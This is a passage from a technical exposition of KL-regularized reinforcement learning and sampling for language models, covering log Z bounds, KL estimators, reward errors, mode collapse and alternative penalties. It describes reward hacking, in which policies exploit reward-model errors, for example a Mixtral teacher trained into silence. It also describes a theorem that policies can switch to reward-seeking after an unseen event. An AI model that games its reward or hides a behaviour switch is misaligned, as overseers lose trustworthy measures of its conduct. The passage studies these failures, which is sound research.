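with w calculated for q = π. For mean guidance, the first is 3.467 − 3.075 = 0.392 and the second is 3.965 − 3.467 = 0.498. Their sum doesn't depend on log Z at all, so with enough exact samples we can measure it even if the bounds are loose.

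Zhao and colleagues used this method to compare the training losses described earlier. For the toxicity and sentiment tasks, they estimated log Z from 500 samples at a time, and the averages from 2,000 samples each from the policy and the target. The resulting 95 percent confidence intervals were mostly between 0.05 and 0.10. An error in log Z would shift the results for every policy by the same amount, so it wouldn't change their ranking.

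### Where exact samples come from

Rejection sampling from the base model is one source of exact samples. Collecting 2,000 of them for the toxicity comparison took several hours, even though the responses were only 20 tokens long.

The infilling task didn't need rejection sampling, because we used the base model's own next ten tokens as the ending. The same approach works for any posterior if we can generate the observation from the response, but then we can't choose the observation.

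Often neither method is practical. When Zhao and colleagues made the toxicity target stricter, which corresponds to lowering β from 1 to 0.1, they had no exact samples and therefore no upper bound. An approximate sample doesn't guarantee an upper bound. With K = 1, for example, using a sample from q in place of the target sample gives the lower bound again.

### The first demonstration on rare outputs

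Zhao and colleagues introduced the bounds in 2024 and used a deliberately difficult target. The small story model from the infilling task had to generate ten tokens that a classifier scored as more than 99 percent likely to be toxic. Rejection sampling from the base model could take hundreds of thousands of attempts to find one such output.

Simple importance sampling from the base model generally found no qualifying output, so its lower bound on log Z stayed at about −36. That number came from a tiny constant added to every weight to avoid taking the logarithm of zero. For comparison, log Z would be −12.6 for an event with a probability of one in 300,000.

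SMC with the same proposal and learned twists eventually brought the two bounds close together. Sampling directly from the twist-induced proposal did so with orders of magnitude fewer samples, and adding resampling to it made no noticeable difference. The comparison leaves out training the twists, which took 5,000 updates with 1,000 samples each. The reduction therefore matters most to someone who will sample from the same target many times.

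### Tests with a known target

Two more recent papers measured sampling error on problems where the target was easier to compute. Rohatgi and colleagues estimated KL divergence from π* on the three-letter task, using trained value networks. VGB had a lower divergence than token-by-token reweighting, and the difference grew with length. Rohatgi and colleagues considered the same measurement infeasible for their language-model tasks, so they compared features such as list lengths instead.

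In *Reject, Resample, Repeat*, Golowich, Chen and colleagues (2026) used the same language model as the base model and the target, with a different prompt for each. We can sample from this target directly and compute the exact twist of any prefix, up to a constant, as the ratio of its probabilities under the two prompts. They could therefore vary the guide's accuracy alone, and found that it strongly predicted the sampling error of SMC.

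On mathematics problems, the guide's accuracy did not predict success in the same way. With 32 particles, SMC beat picking the best of 32 complete responses on most MATH500 problems, but a larger estimated divergence between the guide's prefix distributions and the true ones often accompanied higher accuracy on the problems. Golowich and colleagues don't explain why, but the result means that a test of closeness to π* can't replace a test of task performance.

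Theoretical guarantees can't replace measurement either. Golowich and colleagues prove that the total variation distance between SMC's output and the target is at most √(H² × C × (D + 1)/N), where H is the number of steps, C is the token-level coverage coefficient, D is a limit on the guide's error and N is the number of particles. For 1,000 tokens, a coefficient of 1.5 and a perfect guide, guaranteeing a distance of at most 0.1 takes 150 million particles. *SPECS* (2025) proves that when we choose among n complete responses by weight, the KL divergence from the optimum shrinks at least as fast as n^(−3/2), apart from logarithmic factors. The bound contains an unspecified constant, so we can't use it to calculate the divergence for a particular n.

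### Errors in the KL estimate

Calculating J also requires the policy's KL divergence from the base model, which training software estimates from samples. Writing ℓ for log(π/π_ref), the three common estimators are

k1 = ℓ

k2 = ℓ²/2

k3 = ℓ + exp(−ℓ) − 1

Training also uses the gradient of the estimate, which can be wrong even if the estimate is right. The tables below apply the estimators to the first token of the example, where the base model chooses B with probability 0.30. The gradient is the average derivative with respect to B's logit.

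If the policy chooses B with probability 0.50:

| Estimator | Average | Standard deviation | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0.087 | 0.424 | 0 |
| k2 | 0.094 | 0.037 | 0.212 |
| k3 | 0.087 | 0.024 | 0.200 |
| True value | 0.087 | – | 0.212 |

If it chooses B with probability 0.95:

| Estimator | Average | Standard deviation | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0.963 | 0.826 | 0 |
| k2 | 0.805 | 0.614 | 0.180 |
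| k3 | 0.963 | 2.156 | 0.650 |
| True value | 0.963 | – | 0.180 |

*EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) derives the general result for k1, k2 and k3, three estimators of KL(π ‖ π_ref). On average, k1 has the correct value but the wrong gradient, while k2 has the correct gradient but the wrong value. The value of k3 is also correct on average, but its expected gradient is that of the opposite divergence, KL(π_ref ‖ π).

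*A Comedy of Estimators* reports that practitioners often prefer k3 because it varies less. It does vary less near the base model, but the second table shows that it can vary more when the policy is far from it. In that case, the policy chooses A only 5 percent of the time, and each A gives an estimate of 10.4. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) describes the same problem in language models that generate text by gradual refinement instead of token by token. Rare, extreme spikes in k3 disrupted training, while k2 remained stable.

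A wrong gradient also changes the target policy of training. If we differentiate k3 applied to whole responses in the example, the target policy gives A a probability of 0.320, BC 0.645 and BD 0.035. BD is then six times as likely as under π*, and J is 0.682 instead of 0.693. The test on finished responses detects this, with differences of −0.756, −0.664 and −0.329. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) avoids the problem by reporting the value of k3 but using the gradient of k2. Subtracting β × k1 from the reward without differentiating it also gives the correct average gradient if the samples come from the current policy.

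Training often reuses samples from a slightly older policy, which biases every configuration studied in *A Comedy of Estimators*. Weighting each response by its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one would correct the bias, but the weights vary too much for long responses. If the new policy makes each of 1,000 tokens 1 percent more likely, the weight is about 21,000. We don't need the gradient to measure the finished policy, and we can avoid the bias by averaging k1 over new responses generated from that policy.

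### High-reward responses that nobody has sampled

In the earlier example, the base model solves a problem once in a million attempts, and β = 0.05. The best attainable J is 0.31, but the untuned base model has a J of almost zero. If we test it on a thousand of its own responses, they will almost certainly all be wrong. The differences are then all zero, so the base model passes the first test perfectly. A guide that predicts failure everywhere is consistent from token to token and matches the rewards of every sampled response.

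The lower bound on log Z fails in the same way. With K = 1,000, the lower bound on β log Z is about 0.001, so the shortfall appears close to zero. The upper bound is 0.65, and the wide gap between the bounds shows that something is missing. But computing the upper bound requires an exact sample from π*, which would take about a million attempts by rejection sampling.

Finding a good response in some other way can help. Every term in the sum for Z is positive, so any known response y guarantees that

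β log Z ≥ r(y) + β log π_ref(y)

If all the base model's successes on this problem are the same solution, knowing that solution raises the lower bound to 0.31 without any sampling. A solution written by a person also gives a lower bound, but the base model may assign its exact wording such a low probability that the bound is useless. Many correct solutions that are each extremely unlikely can together contribute a lot to Z, even though no single one gives a useful bound.

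## When the exact optimum is the wrong target

Even if a developer could sample exactly from π* for every prompt, the responses could still be poor, because the reward may contain errors, β may be too small, and the base model has faults.

### Errors in the reward

Let v(y) be the correct reward for response y and e(y) the error in its measured reward, so that r = v + e. Using r instead of v to reweight the base model multiplies the response's odds by exp(e/β). An error of 0.1 gives a factor of 1.6 at β = 0.2 and 7.4 at β = 0.05. If every response to a prompt has the same error, the factors cancel.

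The identity for J also gives the cost of these errors, as *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) shows. If we judge policies by the true reward, the best one is the tilt by v. The tilt by r falls short of it by β times the KL divergence between the two, with the tilt by r as the first argument. Suppose the reward model overrates BD, which deserves 0, and β is 0.2:

| Measured reward of BD | Probability of BD | True average reward | True J |
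|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.006 | 0.819 | 0.693 |
| 0.5 | 0.064 | 0.771 | 0.673 |
| 1 | 0.456 | 0.448 | 0.358 |

An error of 0.5 lowers J by only 0.020, but an error of 1 makes the optimal policy much worse than the untuned base model, whose J is 0.540.

If the reward model's error never exceeds ε in either direction, the loss in true J is at most 2ε for any β and any response length. But reward models usually have weaker guarantees. Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026) note in *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* that theoretical work often assumes only a small average error, such as a small mean squared error on the base model's responses. A small average error still allows large errors on responses the base model rarely produces.

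Adding a fourth response, F, to the example shows the effect. The base model produces F once in a million attempts. The correct reward for F is 0, but the reward model gives it 1.5. The reward model's mean squared error is only about 0.000002.

| β | Probability of F | Measured average reward | True average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.00001 | 0.673 | 0.673 |
| 0.2 | 0.00006 | 0.819 | 0.819 |
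| 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.962 | 0.960 |
| 0.05 | 0.155 | 1.077 | 0.845 |
| 0.03 | 0.993 | 1.497 | 0.007 |

As 1/β increases, the measured reward keeps rising while the true reward eventually collapses. The average true reward changes with 1/β at a rate equal to the covariance of the true and measured rewards under π*, so it peaks where that covariance reaches zero. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) derives conditions under which this decline is inevitable. It proposes HedgeTune, which adjusts the strength of selection to avoid going past the peak. In the paper's experiments, HedgeTune clearly outperformed picking the highest-scoring of several responses.

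Hanneke and colleagues study when a developer can learn a 0/1 reward from labelled base-model responses well enough to pick a correct response from new samples. They prove that this depends on how many pairs of responses can be ambiguous at once, meaning that however we choose a winner from each pair, some candidate reward function fits those choices. If that number is unlimited, learning is impossible. Picking one correct response is still easier than learning a reward accurate enough to define π*.

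### Heavy-tailed errors

A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding a value t falls more slowly than any exponential in t. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if the measured reward is heavy-tailed under the base model, some policies have an arbitrarily high measured reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base model. If the extreme scores come from errors and the true reward is light-tailed, such a policy gains almost no true reward over the base model.

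Their construction takes all responses with rewards above t and raises their total probability to c/t. These responses then contribute at least c to the average. Suppose the base model exceeds t with probability t⁻³, and c is 10:

| t | Base-model probability of exceeding t | New probability | KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁻⁶ | 0.1 | 1.06 |
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁹ | 0.01 | 0.15 |
| 1,000,000 | 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.00001 | 0.0003 |

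In the last row, the policy behaves like the base model 99.999 percent of the time. If the rewards were instead normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, raising the average reward by 10 would require a KL divergence of at least 50.

With a heavy-tailed reward, Z is infinite for every β, so π* doesn't exist. A length limit makes Z finite again, but the policies in the table can still exist if the largest errors are big enough. Kwa and colleagues point out that training might instead find other high-scoring policies that do improve the true reward. They also show that the problem isn't specific to KL. If the error is independent of the true reward and has a sufficiently heavier tail, conditioning on a very high measured reward leaves the average true reward unchanged.

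Light-tailed errors can be much less harmful. Since exp((v + e)/β) is exp(v/β) times exp(e/β), tilting raises the true reward exactly as much as it would without the error, provided that the error is independent of the true reward under the base model and Z is finite. Favouring high errors still adds to the KL penalty, which for normal errors with standard deviation s lowers the true J by s²/(2β). Kwa and colleagues prove that if the true reward has no upper limit, its average under π* grows without limit as β approaches zero.

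This result requires the error to be independent of the true reward v. In an example adapted from their paper, v follows a standard normal distribution. The error is zero unless v is between −1 and 1, where it is normal with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2. Although the error is light-tailed and averages zero at every value of v, it lowers the average true reward under π* from 5 to 0.77 at β = 0.2, because the highest measured rewards come from mediocre responses with large positive errors.

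Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models for heavy-tailed scores, one with 1.4 billion parameters and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. Starling's scores looked approximately normal on 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. The evidence from random tokens was less clear. They also searched for token sequences with high scores. A policy that used the highest-scoring sequence 1 percent of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 but gain less than 0.03 in average reward, so it wouldn't be worth the penalty.

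These results suggest that the errors were light-tailed too, though the search covered only a tiny fraction of possible texts. But other researchers had found in 2023 that optimizing against small reward models eventually lowers the true reward. Kwa and colleagues think this is probably because the errors depend on the true reward, in which case light tails alone don't make the optimum safe.

Bounding the reward rules out the heavy-tailed case but also hides genuine extremes. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, whose real profits are heavy-tailed. With clipped rewards, it would have no incentive to seek huge gains or avoid huge losses. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) instead adjusts the base model's temperature and calibrates the weights of an ensemble. The paper reports less reward hacking (exploitation of errors in the reward) with no loss of performance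 on mathematics and questions about images.

### How much diversity the penalty preserves

Even a perfect reward can give an optimum with little variety. At β = 0.01, a reward difference of 0.1 changes the odds between two responses by a factor of about 22,000. Suppose 1,001 responses are equally likely under the base model, and one earns a reward of 1 while the rest earn 0.9. Under π*, the other thousand together have a probability of only 4 percent. Concentrating on the best response instead of spreading over all 1,001 adds at most 0.01 × log 1,001 = 0.07 to the KL penalty, which is less than the 0.1 gained in reward.

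GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that low diversity can be the correct solution to the problem developers set. At β = 0.001, which they describe as common, a reward difference of 0.1 changes the odds between two answers by a factor of more than 10⁴³. They also attribute low diversity to the fact that equally rewarded answers keep their base-model proportions, whatever β is.

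A KL penalty opposes collapse but needs careful tuning, as *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) claims that the penalty prevents collapse, but its proof shows only that π* gives a positive probability to every response the base model can produce. That probability can be too small to matter. At β = 0.05 in the running example, BD has a probability of about three in a billion.

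GX-Chen and colleagues propose a change to the reward called Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA). The developer chooses a threshold for good responses and takes the good response z with the highest base-model probability as an anchor. Every good response y then receives the reward

r(z) + β log [π_ref(z)/π_ref(y)]

which exactly compensates for differences in base-model probability, so all good responses are equally likely under the new optimum. In the example, with a threshold of 0.6 and β = 0.2, A is the anchor and BC's reward becomes 0.953. A and BC then each have a probability of 0.497. At β = 0.05 they would still be about equally likely, although the original optimum chooses BC almost every time. Whether this is an improvement depends on whether A is really as good as BC for the developer's purposes.

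The first test of MARA trained a 3-billion-parameter model to output either 1 or 2, with equal reward for both. With the ordinary objective, all but one run ended up producing a single number, usually 1, which the base model preferred. With MARA, many runs produced the two numbers about equally often. The exact optimum of the ordinary objective would have kept the base model's ratio of 1s to 2s, so it can't explain why runs collapsed onto one number, especially when that number was 2. Training must have added to the loss of diversity.

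The other results are mixed. On creative questions, these were the scores from a second reward model that training didn't use, along with two measures of diversity:

| Method | Reward | Semantic diversity | Distinct kinds of answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.17 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 0.193 | 3.96 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 0.192 | 3.88 |
| MARA | 1.45 | 0.186 | 4.14 |

RLOO is the training method that MARA modified. The standard errors are about 0.1 for reward and 0.25 for distinct answers, so the differences in the last column could be due to chance. Semantic diversity didn't improve. In drug design, MARA found 4 to 12 percent more high-scoring molecules, but a measure of how many structurally different groups the molecules covered stayed about the same or fell.

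Making good responses equally likely also removes the base model's protection against reward errors. F has a measured reward of 1.5, so MARA counts it as good. At β = 0.2, its target probability rises from 0.00006 to 0.33, and the true average reward falls from 0.819 to 0.53. In practice, training would rarely encounter F, because MARA changes rewards only for the responses it samples.

### The base model as an anchor

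Responses that the base model almost never produces can stay rare under π*. The base model's faults also persist if they don't affect the reward. Suppose 5 percent of the base model's responses contain a particular false claim, and the reward has the same distribution with and without the claim. Then 5 percent of the responses under π* contain it too.

Tilting can also make text from an unwanted source more common. Hubinger and colleagues worry that a predictor conditioned on excellent text may infer that another AI system wrote it. Suppose responses attributed to such a system have 1 percent of the base model's probability, and their average exp(r/β) is 150 times that of the rest. Under π*, their share rises to about 60 percent. Hubinger and colleagues consider predicting another AI system potentially dangerous if that system is malicious, and recommend choosing conditions that make a human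 author more likely.

A base model is also only an imitation of the people whose text it learned from. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue that a policy can stay close to the imitation without staying close to those people. Pretraining makes KL(people ‖ imitation) small and the penalty limits KL(policy ‖ imitation), but safety requires a small KL(policy ‖ people), which the two together don't guarantee. If people never take some action but the imitation takes it once in a million times, a policy that always takes it has a KL divergence of 13.8 nats from the imitation and an infinite one from the people.

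The main theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator, which gives prior probability to every computable explanation of human behaviour, with more for shorter programs. For each explanation, another predicts the same behaviour until some event E and reward-seeking behaviour afterwards. If E has never happened, past data can't distinguish the two, so the imitator must keep giving some probability to the switch, and a policy can exploit this. If describing the switch takes 30 extra bits, switching adds about 21 nats to the KL divergence once, however long the policy then behaves differently. At β = 0.05, the penalty is about 1.04, so switching improves the objective if it gains more reward than that.

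More training data helps only by making new events harder to describe, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this happens extremely slowly. Their theorem applies to an imitator that no computer can run, so they looked for similar behaviour in a real model. They trained the language model Mixtral to play a teacher in 256-token conversations, with another copy playing the student. They rewarded the teacher for positive sentiment in the student's replies. They capped the KL divergence for the whole conversation at 10 or 20 because a fixed penalty was hard to tune.

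With a KL cap of 20, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing too, and each empty reply received a neutral score of 0.5. Most of the KL divergence came from the start of the conversation, because once the conversation had fallen silent, the base model also assigned a high probability to more silence. With a cap of 10, the teacher also tended towards silence, but less consistently. GPT-3.5 rated the base model's teaching above the tuned model's in 85 percent of comparisons at a cap of 10 and 89 percent at a cap of 20. Silence was no less frequent in longer conversations with the same cap, so behaviour can change completely even when the KL per token is low.

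Cohen and colleagues guess, without measuring it, that fewer than one in 22,000 human teachers would behave this way, which would put the policy's KL divergence from human behaviour above 10 nats. The reward was also a poor measure of teaching, so the experiment doesn't separate errors in the anchor from errors in the reward. It does show that a KL cap of 10 or 20 nats can permit simple behaviour that the developer doesn't want.

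One proposed remedy is a pessimistic imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any sufficiently plausible explanation of the demonstrator's behaviour gives it. Suppose one explanation gives two actions probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and another gives them 0.5 and 0.5. The imitator then takes the first action with probability 0.5 and the second with probability 0.4, and asks a person for help with probability 0.1. As long as the true explanation is among the plausible ones, any policy is at least as close to the demonstrator as to the imitator. But nobody yet knows how to compute a good approximation of the imitator for language models, and the method may prevent useful behaviour that no human would show.

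A reference policy can also be too concentrated. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022) studies policies with continuous actions. If the reference policy is a normal distribution with standard deviation s, shifting the mean by δ gives a KL divergence of δ²/(2s²), so halving s quadruples the divergence. In the paper's experiments, the KL term grew very large as s approached zero, and training became unstable even when the reference policy's average actions were reasonable.

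### Adding a constraint

A developer may want helpful responses but also a limit on harm. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, give each response a cost c(y) and require the average cost to stay at or below a budget τ. The optimum is still a tilted distribution, with the reward replaced by

r(y) − λc(y)

where the multiplier λ is the price of one unit of cost. Raising λ never increases the average cost under the optimum, so a simple search can find the value that just meets the budget.

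Suppose BC has a cost of 1, the other responses have a cost of 0, and the budget is 0.3. At β = 0.2, the search gives λ = 0.214, which lowers BC's reward to 0.786. The optimal policy then chooses A with probability 0.691, BC with probability 0.300 and BD with probability 0.009. Its average reward falls from 0.819 to 0.715.

The constraint limits only the average cost. In this example, 30 percent of responses still have the full cost, and because the same λ applies to all prompts, some prompts can exceed the budget if others stay below it. Chittepu and colleagues estimate λ from base-model samples on a small set of prompts, so the estimate may be wrong for a different mix of prompts. They describe the method as a heuristic when it guides individual tokens, because existing token-level guides don't follow the exact optimum. In their experiments, the method improved the balance between helpfulness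 and harmlessness, and worked best for choosing among complete responses.

### Other penalties

We can also replace the KL penalty. Reversing the divergence to KL(π_ref ‖ π) gives an optimum that GX-Chen and colleagues analyse. Another option is the chi-squared divergence, Σ π(y)²/π_ref(y) − 1, whose optimum follows from setting the derivative to zero as before. Each penalty multiplies the base model's probabilities by a different weight, shown here for β = 0.2:

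| Penalty | Weight | A | BC | BD | F, if possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL(π ‖ π_ref) | exp(r/β)/Z | 0.439 | 0.556 | 0.006 | 0.00006 |
| KL(π_ref ‖ π) | β/(Λ − r) | 0.320 | 0.645 | 0.035 | 0.77 |
| Chi-squared | (r − m)/(2β), or 0 if negative | 0.751 | 0.249 | 0 | 0.000003 |

The divergences have different scales, so the same β doesn't give the same penalty strength. The constants Λ and m make the probabilities sum to 1. We have to search for them separately for each prompt because, unlike Z, they can't be written directly as averages. Once we know the constant, we can still compute next-token probabilities by averaging the weight over base-model continuations, just as we average exp(r/β) for the twist.

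The reversed KL gives F a probability of 0.77 because it penalizes a policy for abandoning the base model's usual responses but hardly at all for adding a rare one. The chi-squared penalty instead falls mainly on policies that make rare responses much more likely. If rewards span a range R, it multiplies a response's probability by at most 1 + R/(2β), which is 11 for R = 1 and β = 0.05, compared with 485 million for the usual KL penalty. It also limits the gain in measured reward to the square root of the product of the reward's variance and the divergence, so heavy-tailed errors with finite variance can't produce a large gain at a small divergence. However, the limit on probabilities also applies to correct solutions, so one with a base-model probability of one in a million can rise to at most 11 in a million.

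Cohen and colleagues warn against using total variation distance to limit how far the policy moves from the base model. They prove that under a cap on this distance, only the actions with the highest expected reward become more likely. In the example with F, a cap of 0.2 would let the policy move a probability of 0.2 to F, however rarely the base model produces it.

*Risk-Averse Inference-Time Diffusion Model Alignment with Finite-Sample Guarantees* (Liang and Yu, 2026) keeps the KL penalty but also changes how reward is measured, giving extra weight to the worst outcomes, for example by using the average reward of the worst tenth. For a fixed threshold t, maximizing this average means tilting by the adjusted reward t − 10 × max(0, t − r), so the soft value and the usual samplers still work. But we also have to find the best t, and there may be several local optima. In the running example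 at β = 0.2, the objective peaks at 0.560 when t = 0.6, falls to 0.304 at t = 0.65, and reaches its maximum of 0.576 at t = 1. The policy at the first peak chooses A 85 percent of the time, while the policy at the second almost always chooses BC, so a local search over t could settle on the wrong policy.

Liang and Yu add a quadratic term that leaves a single peak but introduces a small bias. In their image generation tests, the method improved the worst outcomes while keeping the average competitive, but they didn't test it on language models.
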